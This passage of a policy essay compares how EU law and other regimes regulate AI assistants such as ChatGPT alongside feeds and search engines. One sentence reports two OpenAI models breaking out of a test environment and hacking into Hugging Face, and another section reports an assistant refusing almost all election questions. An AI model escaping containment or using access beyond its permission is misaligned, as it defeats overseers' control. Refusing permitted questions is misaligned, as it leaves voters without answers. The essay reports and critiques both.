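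Exclusive supervision gives the AI Office little to enforce against an ordinary assistant, because the AI Act has few duties for one. The AI Office can check that ChatGPT tells people they are talking to an AI and does not use banned forms of manipulation. The stricter duties for high-risk uses start in December 2027 at the earliest, and Hacker and colleagues note that many typical chatbots fall outside them. The Omnibus did not add a systemic-risk assessment for assistants.

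Recital 32 of the Omnibus also calls the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties the "first point of entry" for examining AI in a very large service, although the AI Office can still investigate violations of the AI Act afterwards. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for its opinion on an earlier AI Act assessment. But the Commission needs the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. OpenAI could therefore hand over election tests in a DSA case and refuse to let the AI Office use them, even though both teams work for the Commission.

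### Harms that come from conversation

Supporters of separate rules can point out that an assistant's worst harms may be unrelated to ranking or spreading content. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night for months may become dependent on it, receive encouragement to self-harm or follow bad medical advice. Neither a list of sources chosen without profiling nor an archive of advertisements would help. The DSA's preamble emphasises the "rapid and wide" spread of illegal content, whereas these conversations reach one person.

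Article 34 of the DSA also covers serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and it applies to a service's design as well as its content. In Il Sole 24 Ore, Bassini welcomes the designation partly because EU law previously had no duty to assess systemic risks in the application itself. These points answer the case for separate rules only if the Commission includes ordinary chat in the designation.

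The AI Act's model rules are not a good substitute. Bassini and Palumbo explain that these rules apply to the model before a company builds it into a product, so they do not reach the safeguards in the app. The argument from conversation therefore supports rules for assistants, such as a duty to test them in conversations that last for weeks. Some lawmakers outside the EU have started to write such rules for companion chatbots. A duty of this kind could apply alongside the DSA, since it would not affect how OpenAI assesses its choice of sources.

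### A ban that reaches every provider

The Omnibus also contains the best recent example of a separate rule. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI products that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products intended for this purpose, as well as other products when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

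The ban is much more specific than the DSA's duty to assess and reduce the risk of gender-based violence, under which the Commission has been investigating X and Grok since January. It applies to Grok's own website as well as Grok in X, and to tiny apps as well as very large platforms. A regulator still has to judge what precautions were reasonable, but does not have to show that the harm was systemic.

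Bans work less well for false answers than for fake nude images. Almost everyone agrees that an assistant should not turn a stranger's photograph into a nude image, and the provider can refuse every such request. But no assistant can answer questions about political topics such as fuel tax without sometimes making mistakes, so a ban on false political answers would in effect ban all political answers.

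### Lawful speech

A false or unbalanced statement about a party's tax policy is usually legal. Critics fear that a duty to reduce "negative effects on civic discourse" will push companies to suppress lawful speech, because nobody can say in advance which effects the Commission will object to. Hacker and colleagues review several academic versions of this concern. One is that open-ended risk categories invite political pressure and negotiation with companies. Another is that experts from different fields can describe the same risk in incompatible ways, with no agreed method for choosing between them.

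An assistant can respond to uncertainty by refusing to answer. Suppose that a company earns one cent for answering an election question and expects each wrong answer to add 50 cents to its legal costs. Refusing saves the company money whenever more than 2% of the answers would be wrong. If 5% would be wrong, the company saves 1.5 cents per question by refusing, and 95 of every 100 voters who ask lose a correct answer. Companies sometimes make this choice. Gemini refused almost entirely to discuss the 2024 European elections, though the pressure then seems to have come from bad publicity.

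The DSA partly addresses this, because providers must also protect freedom of information when they reduce other risks. The Commission could make this clearer by judging high refusal rates as critically as high error rates.

Moving the subject into the AI Act would help less, because "harmful manipulation" is also a vague term and the Commission would again be the judge. The underlying problem, as Schaal and colleagues point out on Verfassungsblog, is that the Commission is a political body and also the only enforcer of the DSA's strictest duties. Independent oversight, which they suggest considering, would protect speech more directly than changing which law applies.

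### What compliance costs, and who made the estimates

Schaal and colleagues support designating chatbots but accept that the duties are expensive. For a single large platform, they cite estimates of $150 million from the CCIA Research Center and €260 million a year from the Bertelsmann Stiftung. They do not break down either figure, and they name no outside funder.

CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. These companies fund the group and would benefit from lighter rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a German foundation funded mainly by its stake in the media company Bertelsmann, so it has less obvious reason to exaggerate the burden on technology platforms. Neither publisher's figure should carry much weight without a list of what it includes, since a company would pay for some safety testing and moderation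 even without the rules.

Even the higher estimate does not show that the DSA protects the largest companies from small competitors. If every designated service paid €260 million a year, the cost per monthly user, based on the figures on the Commission's list, would be about €0.71 for Google Search, €1.63 for ChatGPT's search feature and €5.78 for a service with exactly 45 million users. A service with five million users would pay none of it. The cost per user is highest for a company that has just crossed the threshold, which could discourage growth near that point.

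Schaal and colleagues also cite evidence from the GDPR. After it took effect, profits fell by 12.1% at small information technology firms and by 4.6% at large ones, while market concentration rose by 17%. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the GDPR applies to businesses of every size.

Separate model rules could be harder on newcomers. A young company that trains a very large model enters the AI Act's higher level before it has any customers, whereas it would need 45 million EU users to enter the DSA's strictest tier. Hacker and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could consider the provider's size. They also report concerns that risk assessments under several laws could duplicate work and hold back innovation, which is a fair objection to applying both laws without coordination.

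### Later launches

Bertuzzi warned before the designation that the DSA could slow updates to ChatGPT's models. Companies might release a product outside the EU first, as Google did with AI Overviews, though the DSA was not necessarily Google's reason.

The delay depends on how a company organises the work. If OpenAI updated its model every month and spent two weeks assessing each update, Europeans would get each version about two weeks after Americans. The delay would not grow, because OpenAI could develop the next update while it assessed the current one. A two-week wait is worth it to find out that a new model omits half the parties. It is not worth it when the update repairs a dangerous fault, so the Commission should let companies release urgent safety fixes first and assess them afterwards.

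Separate rules would not remove the wait either, since the AI Act also requires evaluation before release. OpenAI would wait least if it ran one set of tests and used the results under both laws.

### Staff and American pressure

On the day the AI Office's powers began, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described Brussels as "the world's top AI regulator". The unit that uses those powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

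The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources but sets no staff numbers, so staffing still depends on the EU's budget process. A more useful provision lets the office recover the full cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules for AI products. The office receives that money only after it has found a violation, so the money cannot pay for its first investigations.

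The DSA team has more experience but is also slow. Schaal and colleagues say a typical investigation takes 18 to 24 months. They also describe American retaliation against EU technology rules, including visa bans on officials such as the former commissioner Thierry Breton and preparations for a trade investigation of the kind that led to tariffs on China.

Schaal and colleagues cite about €6.7 billion in fines on American technology companies in 2024, under competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the DSA, as evidence that the EU can resist pressure. But the first DSA fine came in December 2025, so the total is not evidence about DSA enforcement. Later events are more relevant, because the Commission has since fined X, designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, and issued preliminary findings against Meta, all of them American companies or products. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have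 acted faster, or fined X more, without the pressure.

A separate law for assistants would not solve either problem. The Commission would probably enforce it, and most of the companies would still be American. The law would also need staff to write guidance and deal with appeals, and the AI Office has only just begun to use its existing powers.

### Two layered proposals

Hacker and colleagues propose keeping both laws and making companies carry out a "reciprocal risk analysis". For the fuel-tax question, Google would examine three things about AI Overviews:

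1. How adding the model changes the risks of the search engine, for example because one summary replaces several links as the first thing a voter reads.
2. How the search engine changes the risks of the model, for example because an error that affected a few testers now reaches millions of people.
3. Which risks exist only in the combination, for example when a user posts a false AI answer on a website, the search engine indexes it, and the model cites that page in its next answer.

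The third step is the best reason for a joint analysis, because neither a laboratory test of the model nor a review of ordinary search results would reveal the loop. A joint analysis would also cover cases where several models fail in the same way, which Hacker and colleagues consider a separate source of systemic risk.

Under the proposal, lawmakers would also drop the AI Act's requirements that a risk be specific to the most advanced models and affect the EU market. They could still limit the expensive duties to certain models, using clear thresholds for computing power, capability or company size. The Act could then cover the risk of a widely used older model misleading voters, without making every small developer carry out a full assessment.

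Çetin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moderation by when a company intervenes. "Moderating behaviour" means shaping the model through its training data and feedback from human reviewers, and they connect it mainly with the AI Act. "Moderating content" means filtering or blocking particular prompts and answers once people are using the product, which resembles the DSA's approach. They want oversight of both kinds wherever a company puts its AI search, and guidance on who is responsible when one company builds the model and another builds the product.

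They also want companies to disclose what their training data contains, how they shape the model's behaviour and how they choose sources. Researchers would get structured access to usage data. The designation gives researchers part of this for ChatGPT from January 2027, but not for the Gemini app or Claude. Extending research access to every large assistant would be a smaller change than extending all of the DSA's duties, and it would show whether the other duties are necessary.

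Both proposals leave open which company should fix which fault. A workable rule would make each company responsible for the faults it can fix. If a model has learned a party's policy incorrectly, its maker should correct it for everyone who uses the model. If an assistant cites planted websites, the company that runs the assistant should change how it chooses sources. When one company both makes the model and runs the assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it should publish a single set of measurements for both laws.

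Under the limit on sharing information, the Commission's DSA team could find that a model gives wrong election answers in Latvian, but the Commission could not use that evidence to enforce the AI Act without the company's consent. Lawmakers could let the DSA and AI Act teams share test results while still protecting a company's own explanations and admissions. Companies would then have less reason to fear that a frank risk assessment under one law will lead to a fine under the other.

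## Where other laws and countries draw the line

Other governments have also had to decide whether to regulate AI assistants together with feeds and search engines or separately, and their answers differ. China put generated content under the same rules as feeds and search before ChatGPT existed.

### China's single list of algorithms

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022, nine months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate Article 2 as covering five main types of algorithm that provide information to users: "generative or synthetic", personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The last type includes software that assigns jobs to delivery riders. Feeds, search results and AI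 answers therefore fall under the same article.

Chinese regulators probably did not have AI assistants in mind when they drafted the country's algorithm regulations. The Diplomat's *Understanding China's Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) described generative algorithms as producing content for games, virtual environments and virtual meetings. But the regulations' wording was broad enough to cover chatbots when they arrived.

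Some of the duties work well for all three channels. Article 8 bans algorithms that lead users into addiction, which suits companion chatbots as well as video feeds. Article 9 requires providers to label generated content before it spreads further. Other duties are harder to apply to AI assistants. Under Article 17, a provider must let users either refuse targeting based on their individual characteristics or switch off algorithmic recommendation. A feed without recommendations can still show posts in chronological order, but an assistant can't answer without generating text. Its provider would have to let users refuse targeting, and then decide how much use of the conversation counts as targeting, as OpenAI will have to under Article 38 of the DSA.

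China's strictest duties apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the ability to mobilise society, with no fixed user threshold. These services must file details of their algorithms, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch, and must undergo a security assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates enforcement with the telecommunications, police and market authorities.

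China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms already listed generated content, but regulators wanted more and added separate rules for generative AI in August 2023. These require providers to use lawful training data, work to make answers more accurate and accept the legal responsibility of a content producer. The last requirement settles a question that German courts are still debating. Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*, a consultancy's summary, traces the filing duty in the 2023 rules and several other AI rules back to the 2022 provisions. Chinese assistants must meet both sets of rules.

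The rules' effects are hard to judge. Each filed service must display a filing number, which shows that the company registered its algorithm but not that users are better off. Fines under the 2022 provisions are capped at 100,000 yuan (about €12,000), although officials can also make a service suspend updates.

China's rules also have a purpose that the DSA does not share. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations", and Article 13 forbids them to spread news from outlets that the state has not approved. The rules are a useful example of how to draft a joint definition, but a poor guide to protecting voters. They also give some support to concerns about lawful speech, since one authority can use the same vague duty to influence feeds, search results and AI answers.

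### Australia's code for search engines

Australia regulates online services through industry codes. Companies draft the codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can accept or reject them. In mid-2023 the Commissioner declined to register the proposed code for search engines because it did not cover the generative AI that Microsoft and Google were adding to search. The companies' revised code took effect in March 2024 and requires search engines to reduce the risk that people will use their AI features to find or create the most serious illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images.

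An AI summary on a search page therefore falls under the same code as the links below it, while a standalone assistant falls under other rules. An industry standard that took effect in December 2024 covers generative AI products with a high risk of producing such material, among other services. Codes on age-restricted material have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Moving an assistant out of a search engine would change which rules apply to it, but this matters less than in the EU, because the same regulator enforces similar duties and can seek similar penalties.

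These rules deal with illegal material and the protection of children. They do not require Google or OpenAI to check whether an answer about fuel tax leaves out a political party. Since December 2025, Australia has also required large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, but this rule does not apply to standalone assistants. There is little public evidence so far of how the codes have changed AI answers.

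### The United Kingdom's gap

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts feeds and search engines under one regulator, Ofcom. It covers search services and services on which users share content with each other, if they have links with the UK, according to *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. Both kinds of service must act against illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, protect children from harmful content. These basic duties apply even to small services, since they have no equivalent of the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

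The Act reaches some chatbots and misses others. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions:

- users can interact only with the chatbot, not with each other;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it generates responses;
- it does not generate pornographic content.

In the UK, Ofcom can treat a chatbot that searches several websites as a search service, but it may have no power over one that answers from memory, even if both give a teenager the same dangerous advice about self-harm. The EU has the same difficulty with ChatGPT's answers from memory, but there the dispute is about how far a designation extends, while in the UK a whole product can fall outside the law. How the law applies to products that both search and answer from memory is uncertain in both places. Ofcom's *The Era of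 Answer Engines*, a discussion paper on AI search, takes no view on whether any particular tool is a regulated search service.

The gap affected a case in 2026. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the ministry responsible for online safety, reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok had created. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

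British ministers chose to change the law instead of stretching the definition of a search service. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) told the House of Lords that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. Parliament then gave the government a power, in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to amend the Online Safety Act for AI services. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use this power. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), ministers want views on how to close the gap, not on whether to do so, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

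The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers in the new category would have to assess and reduce the likelihood that their service produces illegal content. Ofcom could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million maximum would apply to any company with qualifying revenue below £180 million, so small chatbot companies would face the largest maximum fines relative to their revenue. Ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

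A separate category for chatbots within the same law would regulate them alongside search engines and social platforms without classifying them as search engines. It would also cover answers generated without a web search, which the EU can regulate only by reading the DSA broadly or amending it. However, the proposal covers only illegal content, so it would exclude a lawful but wrong answer about a party's fuel-tax policy, just as it excludes a lawful but misleading post.

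Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s, by contrast, moves towards separate rules. Smith's *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) quotes a minister as saying that the ban will cover platforms that are for online interaction, let users post material and have "an algorithm". An assistant that talks to one person at a time would not fit that description. Yet Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that more children than adults use chatbots, and that both use them for companionship. Some teenagers might spend more time with assistants once they lose their social media accounts, which is a reason to measure chatbot use before and after the ban.

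Early evidence about the Act's effect is discouraging. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. Exposure might have risen without the law, a caveat that also applies to the study of Facebook posts in Poland and Lithuania. The duties were also new, and Woodhouse expects full implementation only by mid-2027, almost four years after the Act became law. Smith attributes much of the delay to the Act's design, which requires Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents. Chatbot companies could face a similar wait between the new regulations and any detailed guidance.

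### Companion chatbots in the United States

American states have written separate laws for chatbots and feeds. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear in certain circumstances that the companion is not human. California adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break.

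California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant is hard to place, because the same person may ask it to correct a letter and also confide in it. The definition depends on what the product can do, which probably favours including such assistants, but companies could argue otherwise.

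Separate laws also protect minors from personalised feeds. California's 2024 law restricts "addictive feeds", which it defines as personalised selections of media that users generate or share. It exempts material selected using search terms, as long as the service does not keep those terms linked to the user. The definition therefore leaves out most search results and nearly all AI answers. A company such as Meta could have to follow one law for Instagram's feed and another for a companion chatbot in the same app.

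The companion laws are specific enough that a company can tell what it has to do, and in California an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The DSA's duty to assess risks to well-being is much vaguer. But specific rules can miss the harm they target. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night could become dependent on it over several months without ever seeing a reminder that appears after three hours. A duty to assess the whole product would require the company to look for that pattern.

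Companies covered by California's law must start reporting to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether it works. Neither state's companion-chatbot law addresses the fuel-tax question, because a mistake about a party's policy has nothing to do with emotional dependence. A legal duty to correct such a mistake would face strong First Amendment objections.

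### Google's search data and the definition of a search engine

Competition law has produced the most detailed official answer so far to whether a chatbot is a search engine. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted to exclude chatbots, but the European Commission rejected its arguments in July 2026, as PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* describes.

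Alphabet classified chatbots as virtual assistants. It argued that people use them for different purposes and that they cannot handle "navigational" queries, in which someone types the name of a website to reach it. The Commission replied that the law's phrase "any subject" refers to the topic of a query, not the user's intention, and that chatbots can provide a link to a named site.

The Commission also divided the product into a language model, which writes the text, and a search component, which crawls, indexes, retrieves and ranks web pages. It found that the search component does not differ from an ordinary search engine, even when it belongs to a broader service. The two laws define a search engine in almost the same words, so this reasoning strongly supports ChatGPT's classification as a search engine under the DSA when it searches, but it does not support treating an answer from memory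 as a search.

The limits on the data follow the same division. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, recipients may use the data to improve how they understand queries, rank pages and build an index, but not to train general-purpose AI models. For example, OpenAI could use it to find better pages about fuel tax, but not to train its model on the subject.

The Commission's reasoning could also affect Gemini, Google's own assistant. PPC Land reports that, under the decision, Gemini also performs a search engine function when it looks up web pages to support its answers. The Gemini app is still not on the DSA list. A decision under one law does not bind the Commission under the other, but it would be awkward for the Commission to treat the app's web searches as search under competition law and not under the DSA.

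Services can use the label here at a much smaller size than under the DSA's strictest tier. A company needs an average of 50,000 monthly EU search users, compared with 45 million for DSA designation. It must also have offered search in the EU for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. A small assistant could therefore receive Google's data without a yearly DSA audit, though it would need an audit of how it protects the data. The difference is reasonable because the data is meant to help small competitors and the DSA's extra duties are meant to control the risks of very large services.

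Google's earlier offer had almost no effect. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had entered exactly the same words in 13 months, which removed 90% to 100% of unique queries. One company signed up, and it bought only a small sample. The new method puts each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, and removes queries that contain rare terms such as full names.

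The shared data should help an assistant find pages about fuel tax in general, but it will help less with a little-known candidate, whose name the filter would probably remove. Planted stories are most dangerous on such poorly covered subjects, so the data may be least useful on the subjects where voters most need it. Sharing must start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

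### Whether OpenAI could become a gatekeeper

The Digital Markets Act imposes obligations on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and consumers. A Commission report published by the Council of the EU lists seven at the end of 2025: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU's sights* (Bonini, 2026) reported in July that the Commission considered designating ChatGPT "possible" and would examine the figures.

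A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for financial size and users, including 45 million monthly EU users of the service. The law presumes a lasting position only after a service has met the user thresholds for three financial years. ChatGPT's search feature passed 45 million during 2025, so the presumption would probably not apply before 2028 if only search users count. The Commission could designate the company earlier after a market investigation.

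It would also have to choose a category, because generative AI is not on the law's list of regulated services. Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI in Check* sets out three options. Lawmakers could add generative AI to the list, which would require a market investigation of at least 12 months and then new legislation. The Commission could apply the existing duties to AI features inside services it already regulates, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. Or it could designate a chatbot under an existing category, such as search engine or virtual assistant.

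The article doubts that chatbots are virtual assistants, because it reads the definition as mainly about controlling physical devices. That reading has become less convincing, because the definition also covers software that gives access to other services, and the Commission, in its July decision on Android, expects rival assistants to do tasks such as booking a taxi. ChatGPT could fit both categories, depending on what the user asks it to do.

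If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Markets Act, OpenAI would have to share its search data with competitors and rank other companies' services fairly against its own. The ranking duty could matter to voters if OpenAI ever published news, since ChatGPT could not favour OpenAI's articles. But the law aims to keep markets open, so it would not require OpenAI to test whether answers about elections are correct.

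### The British line between AI search and Gemini

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules on how Google treats users and businesses. The designation covers ordinary results, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles). It does not cover the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review.

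One decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers a feed, search results and AI answers, as long as they belong to Google's search service. This helped the CMA address publishers' lost clicks directly. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without disappearing from ordinary results. A newspaper could then decide whether Google may summarise its comparison of party tax policies.

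The CMA's exclusion of Gemini is easier to defend in competition law than a similar exclusion would be under the DSA. Google dominates search, but Gemini competes with ChatGPT, so the CMA has less reason to restrain Gemini. A false answer about an election does the same damage whether or not the company dominates its market, so regulators of systemic risk should not copy the CMA's exclusion.

### The regimes side by side

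The table classifies each regime by how it treats AI answers. Several are joint only for part of an assistant.

| Regime | What shares a rule | Authority | Type | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2022 algorithm rules and later AI rules | Feeds, search and generated content, with extra rules for generative AI | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other authorities | Layered | Filing numbers, but no clear measure of harm |
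| Australia: online safety codes | Search results and AI features in search engines | eSafety Commissioner | Joint inside search engines, separate for standalone assistants | Little public evidence |
| UK: Online Safety Act today | Feeds, search engines and chatbots that search or let users share | Ofcom | Joint, with a gap for other chatbots | No significant change in children's exposure to harm after nine months |
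| UK: proposed amendment | The same services, plus other AI services for illegal content | Ofcom | Joint, with a new category for AI | None until the regulations take effect |
| California and New York: companion laws | Companion chatbots only | New York's attorney general; in California, courts hearing users' claims | Separate | California's reports start in July 2027 |
| EU: Digital Markets Act, search data | Search engines and the search function of chatbots | European Commission | Joint for search only | Data sharing starts in January 2027 |
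| UK: Google's strategic market status | Google's results, AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover, but not Gemini | Competition and Markets Authority | Joint inside Google's search service | Little public evidence |
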